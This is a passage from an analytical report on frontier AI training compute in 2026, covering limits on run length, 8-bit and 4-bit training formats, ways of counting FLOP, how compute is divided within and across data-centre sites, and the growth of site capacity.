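Nine months is therefore not a sharp limit. A six-month run gives up only 6% of the benefit and its model reaches customers almost three months sooner, so commercial pressure favours runs well under nine months. Benefit here means compute adjusted for better methods, while the 4–5x trend counts operations without adjustment, so an 18-month run could set a record for training compute and still produce a weaker model than a rival's shorter run.

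#### The argument applied to Colossus 2

Capacity at Colossus 2 grew so quickly in 2026 that waiting could pay even without better methods. Suppose SpaceXAI had wanted to finish a run at the end of September, using the whole site at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's dates for the site's expansion give three results:

| Plan | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Start in January and keep the original chips for nine months | 2.6e27 FLOP |
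| Start in July with the larger site and train for three months | 3.5e27 FLOP |
| Start in January and add each group of chips as it opens | 6.3e27 FLOP |

The three-month run delivers a third more compute than the nine-month run that keeps its original chips. Adding chips during the nine-month run gives the largest total, but it requires redistributing the model over a growing cluster, and no other large job could use the site from January to September.

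#### Evidence from past runs

The formula describes past decisions poorly. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written during a mentorship programme with Epoch AI in 2023, tested it on 95 training runs. Developers had used GPUs that were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved the compute they got for their money. Within individual years, longer runs didn't generally use less cost-efficient hardware, although the formula implies they should.

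The post also questions two of the assumptions. New chips arrive every one or two years, so delaying a run of a few months usually brings no better hardware. A company can also keep using its chips after the run, so buying many for a short run is less wasteful. Both points favour shorter runs than the formula suggests, or at least don't favour longer ones.

Most of those runs were far smaller than the ones a gigawatt site allows, and developers of small models often use whatever chips they have. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how companies plan their largest runs. It is still consistent with most versions of the upper limit, since its longest run took six months. In a reply to the post, Epoch wrote that developers mainly weigh the improvement during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. Epoch still expected a limit of about a year to hold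 while hardware and methods kept improving at recent rates.

#### The end of a source of growth

Longer runs have contributed a good deal to the 4–5x trend. Epoch AI found that training time among the largest language models since 2020 grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. At that rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so the growth may already have ended.

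Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how much slower training compute would have grown without longer runs. The compute used to train the largest models grew 4.8x a year. It would have grown 3.2x a year if each model's hardware had run for exactly one year. Only 19 models had enough data for the second estimate, and its 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x just reaches the lower end of the 4–5x trend.

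A developer can triple a run's compute by extending it from three months to nine, but only once. A nine-month run on all of Colossus 2's present chips at 40% utilisation would deliver 1.4e28 FLOP, just below the 1.5e28 needed to stay on trend at the end of 2027. To finish by then, it would have to start by early April 2027.

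## Counting operations done in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

The run sizes above assume 16-bit arithmetic, in which one million H100-equivalents deliver 3.1e27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The same chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so they would deliver 1e6 × 1.98e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 = 6.2e27 FLOP in the same time and with the same power. The trend for the end of 2026 is 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP, which lies between the two totals. Which total to use depends partly on how much an 8-bit operation contributes to training.

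### How a number fits into 16, 8 or 4 bits

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold an exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and the rest hold its digits, called the mantissa. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Steps between 1 and 2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
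| BF16, the usual 16-bit format | 8 | 7 | 128 | 3.4e38 |
| FP8, in its more precise version | 4 | 3 | 8 | 448 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

A 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. A chip converting to this format rounds 2.4 to 2 and 5.2 to 6. Many numbers in a neural network are much smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, and plain rounding would turn them all into zero.

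Training software avoids this with scale factors. It divides each block of numbers by a common factor so that the largest becomes 6, rounds the results, and stores the factor with the block. If the largest number is 0.03, the factor is 0.03 ÷ 6 = 0.005, and the block can hold 0, 0.0025, 0.005 and so on up to 0.03. A single outlier can cause the other numbers in the block to be rounded to zero. If this block also contained a 3, the factor would rise to 0.5, and every number below 0.125 would become zero.

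Small blocks limit the damage because an outlier affects fewer neighbours. In MXFP4, an open 4-bit standard, each block of 32 numbers shares a factor, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and finer factors, according to the company's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Each NVFP4 factor takes 8 bits, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per number. Blocks can be larger in 8-bit training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one factor for every 128 × 128 block of parameters (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

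### Which parts of a training step use fewer bits

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is in its linear layers, which multiply the incoming data by the parameters. In training, each layer needs three matrix multiplications. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the previous layer, and the third calculates how to change the layer's parameters. Together they give the 6 in the formula for training compute. In low-precision training, these multiplications take 8-bit or 4-bit inputs and produce results in 16 or 32 bits.

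Other parts of the calculation stay in higher precision. DeepSeek did this for the first and last steps of the network, the attention mechanism, and the gating that chooses which parts of the model process a token. Training software also keeps a master copy of the parameters in more bits, usually 32, because each training step changes them only slightly. In BF16, the next value above 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to 1 would leave it unchanged after rounding.

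Training in 4 bits needs further precautions. For its 12-billion-parameter test model, Nvidia used four:

- It kept about 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, in 16 bits.
- It mixed the numbers in each group of 16 so that an outlier spread over the whole group. Both inputs to a multiplication went through the same mixing, which cancels out in the result.
- It scaled the parameters in 16 × 16 blocks, so that the prediction and the error calculation used the same rounded parameters.
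- It rounded gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change, at random. A 2.2 became 2 four times out of five and 3 once in five, so the average was right. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and the error would build up over many steps.

Removing any one of these made the model learn less well.

Keeping some of the work in 16 bits also reduces the gain in speed. Nvidia rates a GB200 as four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and a GB300 as six times as fast. If 15% of the work stays in 16 bits, the overall gain is 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4) = 2.8 times on a GB200 and 3.4 times on a GB300.

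The actual gain can be far smaller. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model with Nvidia's 4-bit recipe was only about 20% faster than in BF16. This would happen if the multiplications that became four times faster had taken up less than a quarter of the training time. Large models spend more of their time on these multiplications and should gain more. Even 8-bit arithmetic can at most double the speed, and the H100s in the Megatron Core test reached only 19% of their 8-bit peak.

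### Evidence from 8-bit training

DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for DeepSeek-V3. After about a trillion tokens, pretraining loss was within 0.25% of the loss from training in BF16, a difference that DeepSeek considered no larger than the random variation between runs.

To multiply matrices, a chip adds up thousands of products. DeepSeek's H800s kept only about 14 bits of each running total, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

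According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no developer of a large open model had trained in 8 bits before DeepSeek-V3. The practice has since become common, and strong evidence supports it.

### Evidence from 4-bit training

Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with the same model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a difference Nvidia suspects was noise.

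Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best elements of several 4-bit recipes and reduced the gap to BF16. They also found that short tests can mislead, because the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits trained normally for 300 billion tokens before its loss shot up. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit arithmetic to more of the training process, but by that standard its 64 billion tokens are too few to show that the method is stable.

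Nvidia has since used NVFP4 to train much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens in the largest 4-bit pretraining run that Nvidia knows of.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | How much higher the loss was |
|---|---|---|---|
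| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Over 1.5% at the end, against 8-bit |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | About 1.5%, against BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2%, against BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, about 3 billion per token | 1 trillion | Under 0.81%, against BF16 |
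| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84%, against BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion per token | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average, against short BF16 segments |

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia took the 4-bit model at three points, continued training each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and measured how much the loss improved. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a model trained in BF16 from the start, because such a model, which Nvidia didn't train, might have done better than these copies.

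The run also became unstable twice. Nvidia traced the first instability, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a different loss of precision. To save time, engineers had switched from 32 to 16 bits for adding up gradients in the output layer, and small contributions were lost. Nvidia never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 didn't help, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, although the model had already trained on months' worth of data in 4 bits. Nvidia finished the run by lowering the learning rate early and stopping at 20 trillion tokens.

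Even Nemotron 3 Ultra is small compared with what a gigawatt site could train. Its pretraining took 6 × 5.5e10 × 2e13 = 6.6e24 FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than 1% of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Other companies may have done larger low-precision training runs without publishing the results.

#### What the loss can hide

Two training runs with almost the same loss can produce models that differ in how many facts they recall. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times, then tested how many of the facts each model could recall. To reach the same recall, a model trained in NVFP4 needed 1.32 times as many exposures to a fact as one trained in BF16, although the loss differed by only 0.5%. When the biographies were scattered through ordinary web text, the factor was 1.52 and the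 loss differed by 2%.

This is because loss is an average over all tokens, and rare facts account for few of them. Judging a remedy by loss can therefore make it look better than it is. An adapted version of Nvidia's recipe removed 60% of the loss gap in the first experiment but only 42% of the extra repetition, measured on a logarithmic scale. For 8-bit training, the factor was 1.11, too small for Lu and Zhang to distinguish clearly from no effect. Their main model was more than ten thousand times smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra, and they simulated the 4-bit arithmetic in software, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

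#### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers have also tried to predict the best format for a given amount of compute. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in fewer bits is like training a model with fewer parameters. *QuEST* (2025) uses a formula of this kind:

loss = A ÷ (e × N)^α + B ÷ D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A, B, E, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and e is the share of the parameters that effectively remains in a given format. A format is worth using if the extra parameters it allows outweigh the loss in e. In *QuEST*'s experiments, the best trade-off was at about 4 bits.

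*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the best precision rises with the compute budget. The prediction step should move to more than 4 bits first, while the two steps that process the error can stay in NVFP4 up to larger budgets. If this holds at gigawatt scale, the largest runs will have the least reason to use 4 bits for all three steps.

### Three ways to count

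An operation count based on parameters and tokens doesn't depend on the number format. Training the same model on the same data in 8 bits instead of 16 takes the same number of operations but less time. The count doubles only if the developer uses the time saved to train a larger model or process more data. A count based on hardware can be off by a factor of two if the analyst assumes the wrong format.

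#### Every operation counts once

Epoch AI's *Estimation* follows this rule, and Epoch counts whole-number operations instead for older models that used them. Laws on AI models also give operations with fewer bits the same weight as others. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 1e25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 of 2025 set a threshold of 1e26 integer or floating-point operations for frontier models. At 40% utilisation, a developer would therefore reach California's threshold after about 70 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 35 million in 8-bit.

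#### Conversion to 16-bit equivalents

On chips that are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, this method counts two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation. It measures how much hardware a run occupied and for how long, so a developer can't raise the count by changing the format. The US export rules of October 2023 scored chips in a similar way, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so an H100 gets almost the same score in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. But counting this way ignores what the operations achieved, and would give an 8-bit run half the credit of a 16-bit run that trained practically the same model.

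#### Weighting by the effect on the model

The third method counts the 16-bit operations that would have produced an equally good model. Nvidia's comparison of NVFP4 and MXFP4 allows a rough estimate. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. Reducing the loss by one percentage point therefore took about 36% more computation.

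At that rate, DeepSeek's gap of 0.25% makes an 8-bit operation worth at least 0.93 of a 16-bit one. In Nvidia's 4-bit recipe, an average operation is worth between 0.63 (for a gap of 1.5%) and 0.88 (for a gap of 0.4%). The exchange rate is uncertain at larger scales. As models grow, each further improvement in loss takes more computation, so closing the same gap would too. But the gap seems to shrink in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of less than 1% for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and less than 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion.

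The next table applies all three methods to a 90-day run on GB200s equal to one million H100s. It assumes 40% utilisation in every format and, for the 4-bit run, that 15% of the work stays in 16 bits. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures are therefore upper limits.

| Way of counting | 16-bit run | 8-bit run | 4-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation once | 3.1e27 | 6.2e27 | 8.5e27 |
| 16-bit equivalents | 3.1e27 | 3.1e27 | 3.1e27 |
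| Weighted by effect on loss | 3.1e27 | 5.7e27 | 5.4e27–7.5e27 |

Moving from 16 to 8 bits nearly doubles the useful computation. Moving on to 4 bits may add a third or nothing at all.

### Growth from a change of format

The next table gives the 8-bit totals for the four large sites, again assuming 90 days of training at 40% utilisation on every chip at each site.

| Site | 8-bit run, FLOP | Share of end-2026 trend | Share of end-2027 trend |
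|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 9.1e27 | 182–227% | 36–61% |
| Abilene | 6.3e27 | 125–157% | 25–42% |
| New Carlisle | 5.0e27 | 101–126% | 20–34% |
| Prometheus | 4.7e27 | 95–118% | 19–32% |

In 16-bit arithmetic, only Colossus 2 reaches the trend for the end of 2026. In 8-bit, all four sites do, although Prometheus stays below the upper end of the range. Someone who compared a 16-bit record from 2025 with an 8-bit run in 2026 could conclude that growth had returned to 4–5x a year, even though half of the increase came from the switch to 8-bit.

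Developers can also switch to a lower-precision format only a few times. The move from 16 to 8 bits is worth about half a year of growth on the 4–5x trend. Developers could gain somewhat more from 4-bit arithmetic, but they can't go much lower than that.

The opposing view is that lower-precision operations are a normal source of growth. If an 8-bit operation trains a model almost as well as a 16-bit one, doing twice as many provides about twice as much useful computation. Faster chips and larger budgets have the same effect, and nobody subtracts those from the trend. The trend already includes an earlier change of format. Epoch AI notes that developers typically trained in 32 bits before 2019, and it counts those operations the same as later 16-bit ones in its growth rates since 2010.

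The evidence on 8-bit training supports counting every operation once, which is also the only method consistent with how Epoch measured the trend. An 8-bit run that reaches 5e27 FLOP would therefore be on the trend, but it would be weaker evidence about future growth than a 16-bit run of the same size.

Grok 4, the record run of 2025, may have been trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's estimate for the run implies a utilisation of 57% if xAI used 16 bits, but only about 29% if it used 8 bits. The lower figure is more plausible for such a large cluster, but the estimate is too rough to settle the question. If Grok 4 was trained in 8 bits, its successors should be compared with it on their 8-bit totals, and switching from 16 to 8 bits would not double their compute relative to Grok 4's.

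### Why Rubin makes the format matter more

On the H100, the GB200 and the GB300, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. On Rubin, it is 4.4 times as fast.

| | GB200, FLOP/s | Rubin, FLOP/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5e15 | 4e15 | 1.6x |
| 8-bit | 5e15 | 1.75e16 | 3.5x |
| 4-bit, for training | 1e16 | 3.5e16 | 3.5x |

Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grew 36% a year. Rubin's 16-bit gain of 1.6x equals about a year and a half of growth at that rate, and developers get the rest of its advantage only if they use fewer bits. NVIDIA projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many GPUs with Rubin as with the GB200. That would be impossible in 16-bit arithmetic unless utilisation also rose sharply.

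Nvidia lists total speeds for a 100 MW Rubin site, and ten times those figures give a gigawatt. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, such a site would deliver:

- 16-bit: 1.6e21 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 = 5.0e27 FLOP.
- 8-bit: 7.0e21 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 = 2.2e28 FLOP.

The 8-bit run would be on the trend for the end of 2027, about 1.5e28 to 2.5e28 FLOP. The 16-bit run would reach only a fifth to a third of that. Both estimates use Nvidia's count of 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt. With Foxconn's count of 256,000, the 16-bit run would fall to 3.2e27 FLOP and the 8-bit run to 1.4e28.

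Training in 4 bits would help on Rubin only if developers changed the current recipes. With 15% of the work in 16 bits, the site would deliver about 2.0e28 FLOP, slightly less than in 8-bit arithmetic, because the 16-bit layers would take most of the time. Nvidia's 2025 paper suggests that these layers could use 8 bits instead, which would avoid the problem.

Converting Rubin runs to 16-bit equivalents also becomes ambiguous. An 8-bit run of 1e28 FLOP equals 5e27 if converted by number of bits, but 2.3e27 if converted by chip speed. Forecasts that don't state the format are just as hard to compare. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov lowered an estimate for a 2027 model from 6e27 FLOP in 8 bits to about 1.5e27 in 16 bits in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, but the two runs would take almost the same time on Rubin chips.

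## How much of a site goes to one run

The totals so far assume that a single run uses every chip at a site for 90 days. But developers usually divide their chips among many jobs, and they sometimes combine chips from several sites for the largest runs.

### Company, site, training system and run

- A company's total compute is every chip it can use, owned or rented, wherever it is.
- A site is one campus, which may have several users.
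- A training system is the set of chips that work together on one run.
- A run is one model's training, which occupies a training system for weeks or months.

At Colossus 2, all four differ. SpaceXAI owns about 1.75 million H100-equivalents at its two Memphis sites, 1.475 million of them at Colossus 2, but other companies use all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX's stock-market filing describes Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" in May 2026. The same passage covers Anthropic's access to both sites but doesn't specify how the chips are divided. Colossus 2 had 556,000 H100-equivalents at the time, so Grok 5's training system began at no more than 38% of the site's present size.

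Anthropic's share has probably grown since. The May agreements were worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Some of that money may be for chips that SpaceX has yet to install. Either party can end the May agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could take chips back for a large run of its own.

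The next table shows what a 90-day run would deliver with different shares of Colossus 2, at 40% utilisation.

| Share of the site | 16-bit run, FLOP | 8-bit run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5e27 | 9.1e27 |
| Three quarters | 3.4e27 | 6.8e27 |
| Half | 2.3e27 | 4.5e27 |
| One quarter | 1.1e27 | 2.3e27 |

A run would need 88% of the site with 16-bit arithmetic, or 44% with 8-bit, to reach 4e27 FLOP, the lower end of the trend for the end of 2026.

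### What else the chips do

A large run competes with several other uses:

- **Serving customers.** Demand can exceed supply. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic made use during peak hours count more heavily against subscribers' limits before it rented the Colossus chips.
- **Experiments.** Developers test ideas on smaller models before they commit to a large run, and they train some models that they never release.
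- **Generating text for training.** This includes synthetic data and the attempts that models make in reinforcement learning.
- **Smaller models.** Companies sell cheaper, faster models alongside their largest one, and each needs training.
- **Internal use and safeguards.** Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list evaluations, the company's own coding agents and the programs that check for misuse.
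- **Nothing.** Some chips are spares, under repair or in new racks that haven't started work.

AI companies differ in how they split compute between serving customers and research. OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to the company's filing, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

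Even within research, the runs that produce released models are a small part of spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. For two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it takes research spending from stock-market filings and estimates the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, an assumed utilisation and the hourly price of renting a GPU.

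| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video generator, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often. But each percentage covers every model the company released in the period, so the largest single run had a smaller share.

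These are the best published figures, but only one of the three companies was at the frontier, and its figure is two years old.

### Company-level compute

At the end of 2025, five developers had most of the computing capacity used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates this capacity from power capacity disclosures, financial filings and its own research on data centres.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
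|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and other products, and Google rents many out. The figure for OpenAI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

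A developer's best-known site can be a small part of its total computing capacity. Abilene then had 255,000 H100-equivalents, about 15% of what OpenAI used. New Carlisle had a larger share, about 40% of Anthropic's capacity.

In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year. Spending doesn't track capacity exactly, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing capacity grew about 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's calculations.

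At 4x a year, capacity grows tenfold in twenty months, but the record for a single run only doubled in the twenty months from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough because the two models come from different companies, but it suggests that the share of a developer's compute used for its largest run has fallen to about a fifth of what it was in early 2025. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't fully explain the slowdown since then. A developer could make its next run several times larger by giving it more of the capacity it already has.

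The figures for OpenAI allow an estimate of a run at the end of 2026 if the company divides its compute as before:

- Half of the compute goes to research, and a tenth of that to final runs. That is 5% of the year's total, or 18 days of work by a fleet of average size.
- A fleet that quadruples over the year averages 54% of its final size, so this equals about 10 days of work by the year-end fleet.
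- Fourfold growth in 2026, which Epoch AI considered likely in May, would bring that fleet to about 7 million H100-equivalents.
- Total: 7e6 × 9.9e14 × 0.4 × 8.64e5 seconds = 2.4e27 FLOP.

If one model received all of it, the run would reach 48–60% of the trend in 16-bit arithmetic and match it in 8-bit. A 90-day run would occupy about 780,000 H100-equivalents, three quarters of Abilene, and leave OpenAI eight ninths of its chips for other work.

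### A third of a site for three months

If a developer gives one run a third of a site like Abilene, with about one million H100-equivalents, for 90 days, the result is:

- Peak speed: 333,000 × 9.9e14 = 3.3e20 FLOP/s.
- Speed at 40% utilisation: 1.3e20 FLOP/s.
- Total: 1.3e20 × 7.8e6 seconds = 1.0e27 FLOP.

This total is close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and is 20–26% of what the trend requires at the end of 2026. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would raise it to 2.1e27 FLOP, or 41–51% of the trend. To reach 4e27 FLOP on a third of the site, the developer would have to train for almost a year in 16-bit arithmetic or about six months in 8-bit.

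The whole site would deliver the same amount in one month. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's could therefore have used a large part of a gigawatt site briefly or a much smaller cluster for longer.

### One run across several campuses

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a run isn't limited to a single site. Usually, each campus holds a complete copy of the model. In every training step, each campus computes gradients on different text. The campuses then exchange and average these gradients and apply the same update to every copy.

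The amount of data depends on the model's size. Suppose two campuses, each with 500,000 H100-equivalents, train a model with 5 trillion parameters that uses 500 billion of them per token.

- Speed of each campus at 40% utilisation: 2.0e20 FLOP/s.
- Work per token: 6 × 5e11 = 3e12 FLOP.
- Tokens per campus in a two-second step: about 130 million.
- Gradients to send, at 16 bits each: 5e12 × 16 = 8e13 bits, or 80 terabits.
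- Speed needed to send them within two seconds: 40 terabits per second in each direction.

A modern pair of optical fibres carries roughly 30 to 70 terabits per second, and long-distance cables can contain hundreds of pairs. One or two pairs could therefore connect two campuses, if the company has the fibre and the equipment at both ends. The chips also have to keep calculating while the gradients travel. If they stopped for two seconds after every two-second step, utilisation would halve.

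Delay is less of a problem for this method, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km of fibre, a small part of a two-second step. Delay would be a serious problem if a developer split each layer of the model between campuses, because the chips would have to exchange results many times per step.

SpaceX reportedly ran into delays when it tried to connect its Memphis campuses. Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two campuses, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Light covers 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone can't explain the delays. Old network equipment, which Constantin also mentions, and mixed generations of chips are more likely causes. A company can join campuses, but it has to build the network for it.

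By Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2026, Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If a single run used all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, leaving no capacity for other jobs, it would total 3.7e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly below the trend for the end of 2026.

Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each campus train its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging the copies. Averaging every 100 steps would cut the required speed in the example from 40 to 0.4 terabits per second. But the copies diverge between averages, and the model may learn less from the same text.

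Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across campuses. A distant campus that only generates attempts occasionally needs a fresh copy of the parameters, and it sends back a small amount of text. Sending 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits each every ten minutes requires 0.07 terabits per second, about 600 times less than exchanging gradients at every step. Campuses without a special network between them could therefore contribute to the same model, and the size of the largest site matters less as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of total training compute.

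### What counts as one run

Denain and Wu count a model's pretraining and all its later training as one run, as Epoch's database does. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with the original run, toward its compute threshold. These rules are clear when a company trains a model once and releases it, but less clear when it keeps training the same base model for months, as many companies do.

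Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 2e27 FLOP, adds 5e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning and releases model A. The developer then continues pretraining the base model with another 1e27 FLOP, adds another 5e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning and releases model B.

| What is counted | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Largest uninterrupted job | 2.0e27 |
| Everything that went into model A | 2.5e27 |
| Everything that went into model B | 3.5e27 |
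| All computation by the developer | 4.0e27 |
| Models A and B added together | 6.0e27 |

The last figure counts the first stage of pretraining twice. Denain and Wu avoid this double counting when they add up a company's runs. For the 4–5x trend, the right figure under Epoch's convention is 3.5e27, which makes the trend easier to reach. The case for keeping runs under nine months depends on the assumption that the developer has nothing to sell until the end. A developer who releases model A along the way can keep adding to the same base for a year or more.

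#### Reinforcement learning

Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, each token the model learns from takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter, compared with 6 in pretraining. All of these operations count toward the run's total, since the model couldn't learn without the attempts.

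Chips are also less efficient at reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning. Hardware estimates that use 40% throughout are therefore too high for a run with a long reinforcement learning stage. If a site of one million H100-equivalents spent 45 days on pretraining at 40% and 45 days on reinforcement learning at 10%, it would deliver 1.9e27 FLOP, compared with 3.1e27 at 40% throughout.

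#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose a teacher that took 1e27 FLOP to train and uses 1 trillion parameters per token writes 10 trillion tokens for a student that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

- Training the student: 6 × 1e11 × 1e13 = 6e24 FLOP.
- Generating the text: 2 × 1e12 × 1e13 = 2e25 FLOP.
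- Training the teacher: 1e27 FLOP.

The student's total is 6e24, 2.6e25 or just over 1e27 FLOP, depending on whether an analyst includes the generated text and the teacher's training. The teacher's training should be counted under the teacher, which already has its own entry in the database. The generated text is harder to classify. Denain and Wu treat synthetic data as research spending outside the final run, but a model's attempts in reinforcement learning are also generated text, and they count towards its run. A developer that moved text generation from synthetic data production to reinforcement learning, or the reverse, would therefore change its model's official training compute even though the chips did much the same work.

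Customers' conversations make the line even harder to draw, because a company can serve a customer and later train on the exchange. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record such traffic separately when they disclose how they use their chips. The operations that answered the customer would have happened anyway, so it makes sense to count only the training that follows as part of the run.

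## Whether sites keep growing after 2026

No present site could reach the trend level for the end of 2027 with a 90-day run, even if every chip used 8-bit arithmetic. Returning to the trend therefore depends partly on building larger sites.

### Two growth rates

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. In a separate analysis from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year. Capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Dividing one rate by the other gives the contribution of better chips:

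3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4x a year.

Part of that gain comes from the series starting with an inefficient site. The record-holder in August 2024 was Google's Papillion campus, whose old TPUs provide only 0.34 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Colossus 1 opened a few weeks later with 0.72 million per gigawatt, and Colossus 2 now has 1.18 million. From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, computing capacity per watt grew only about 1.25x a year.

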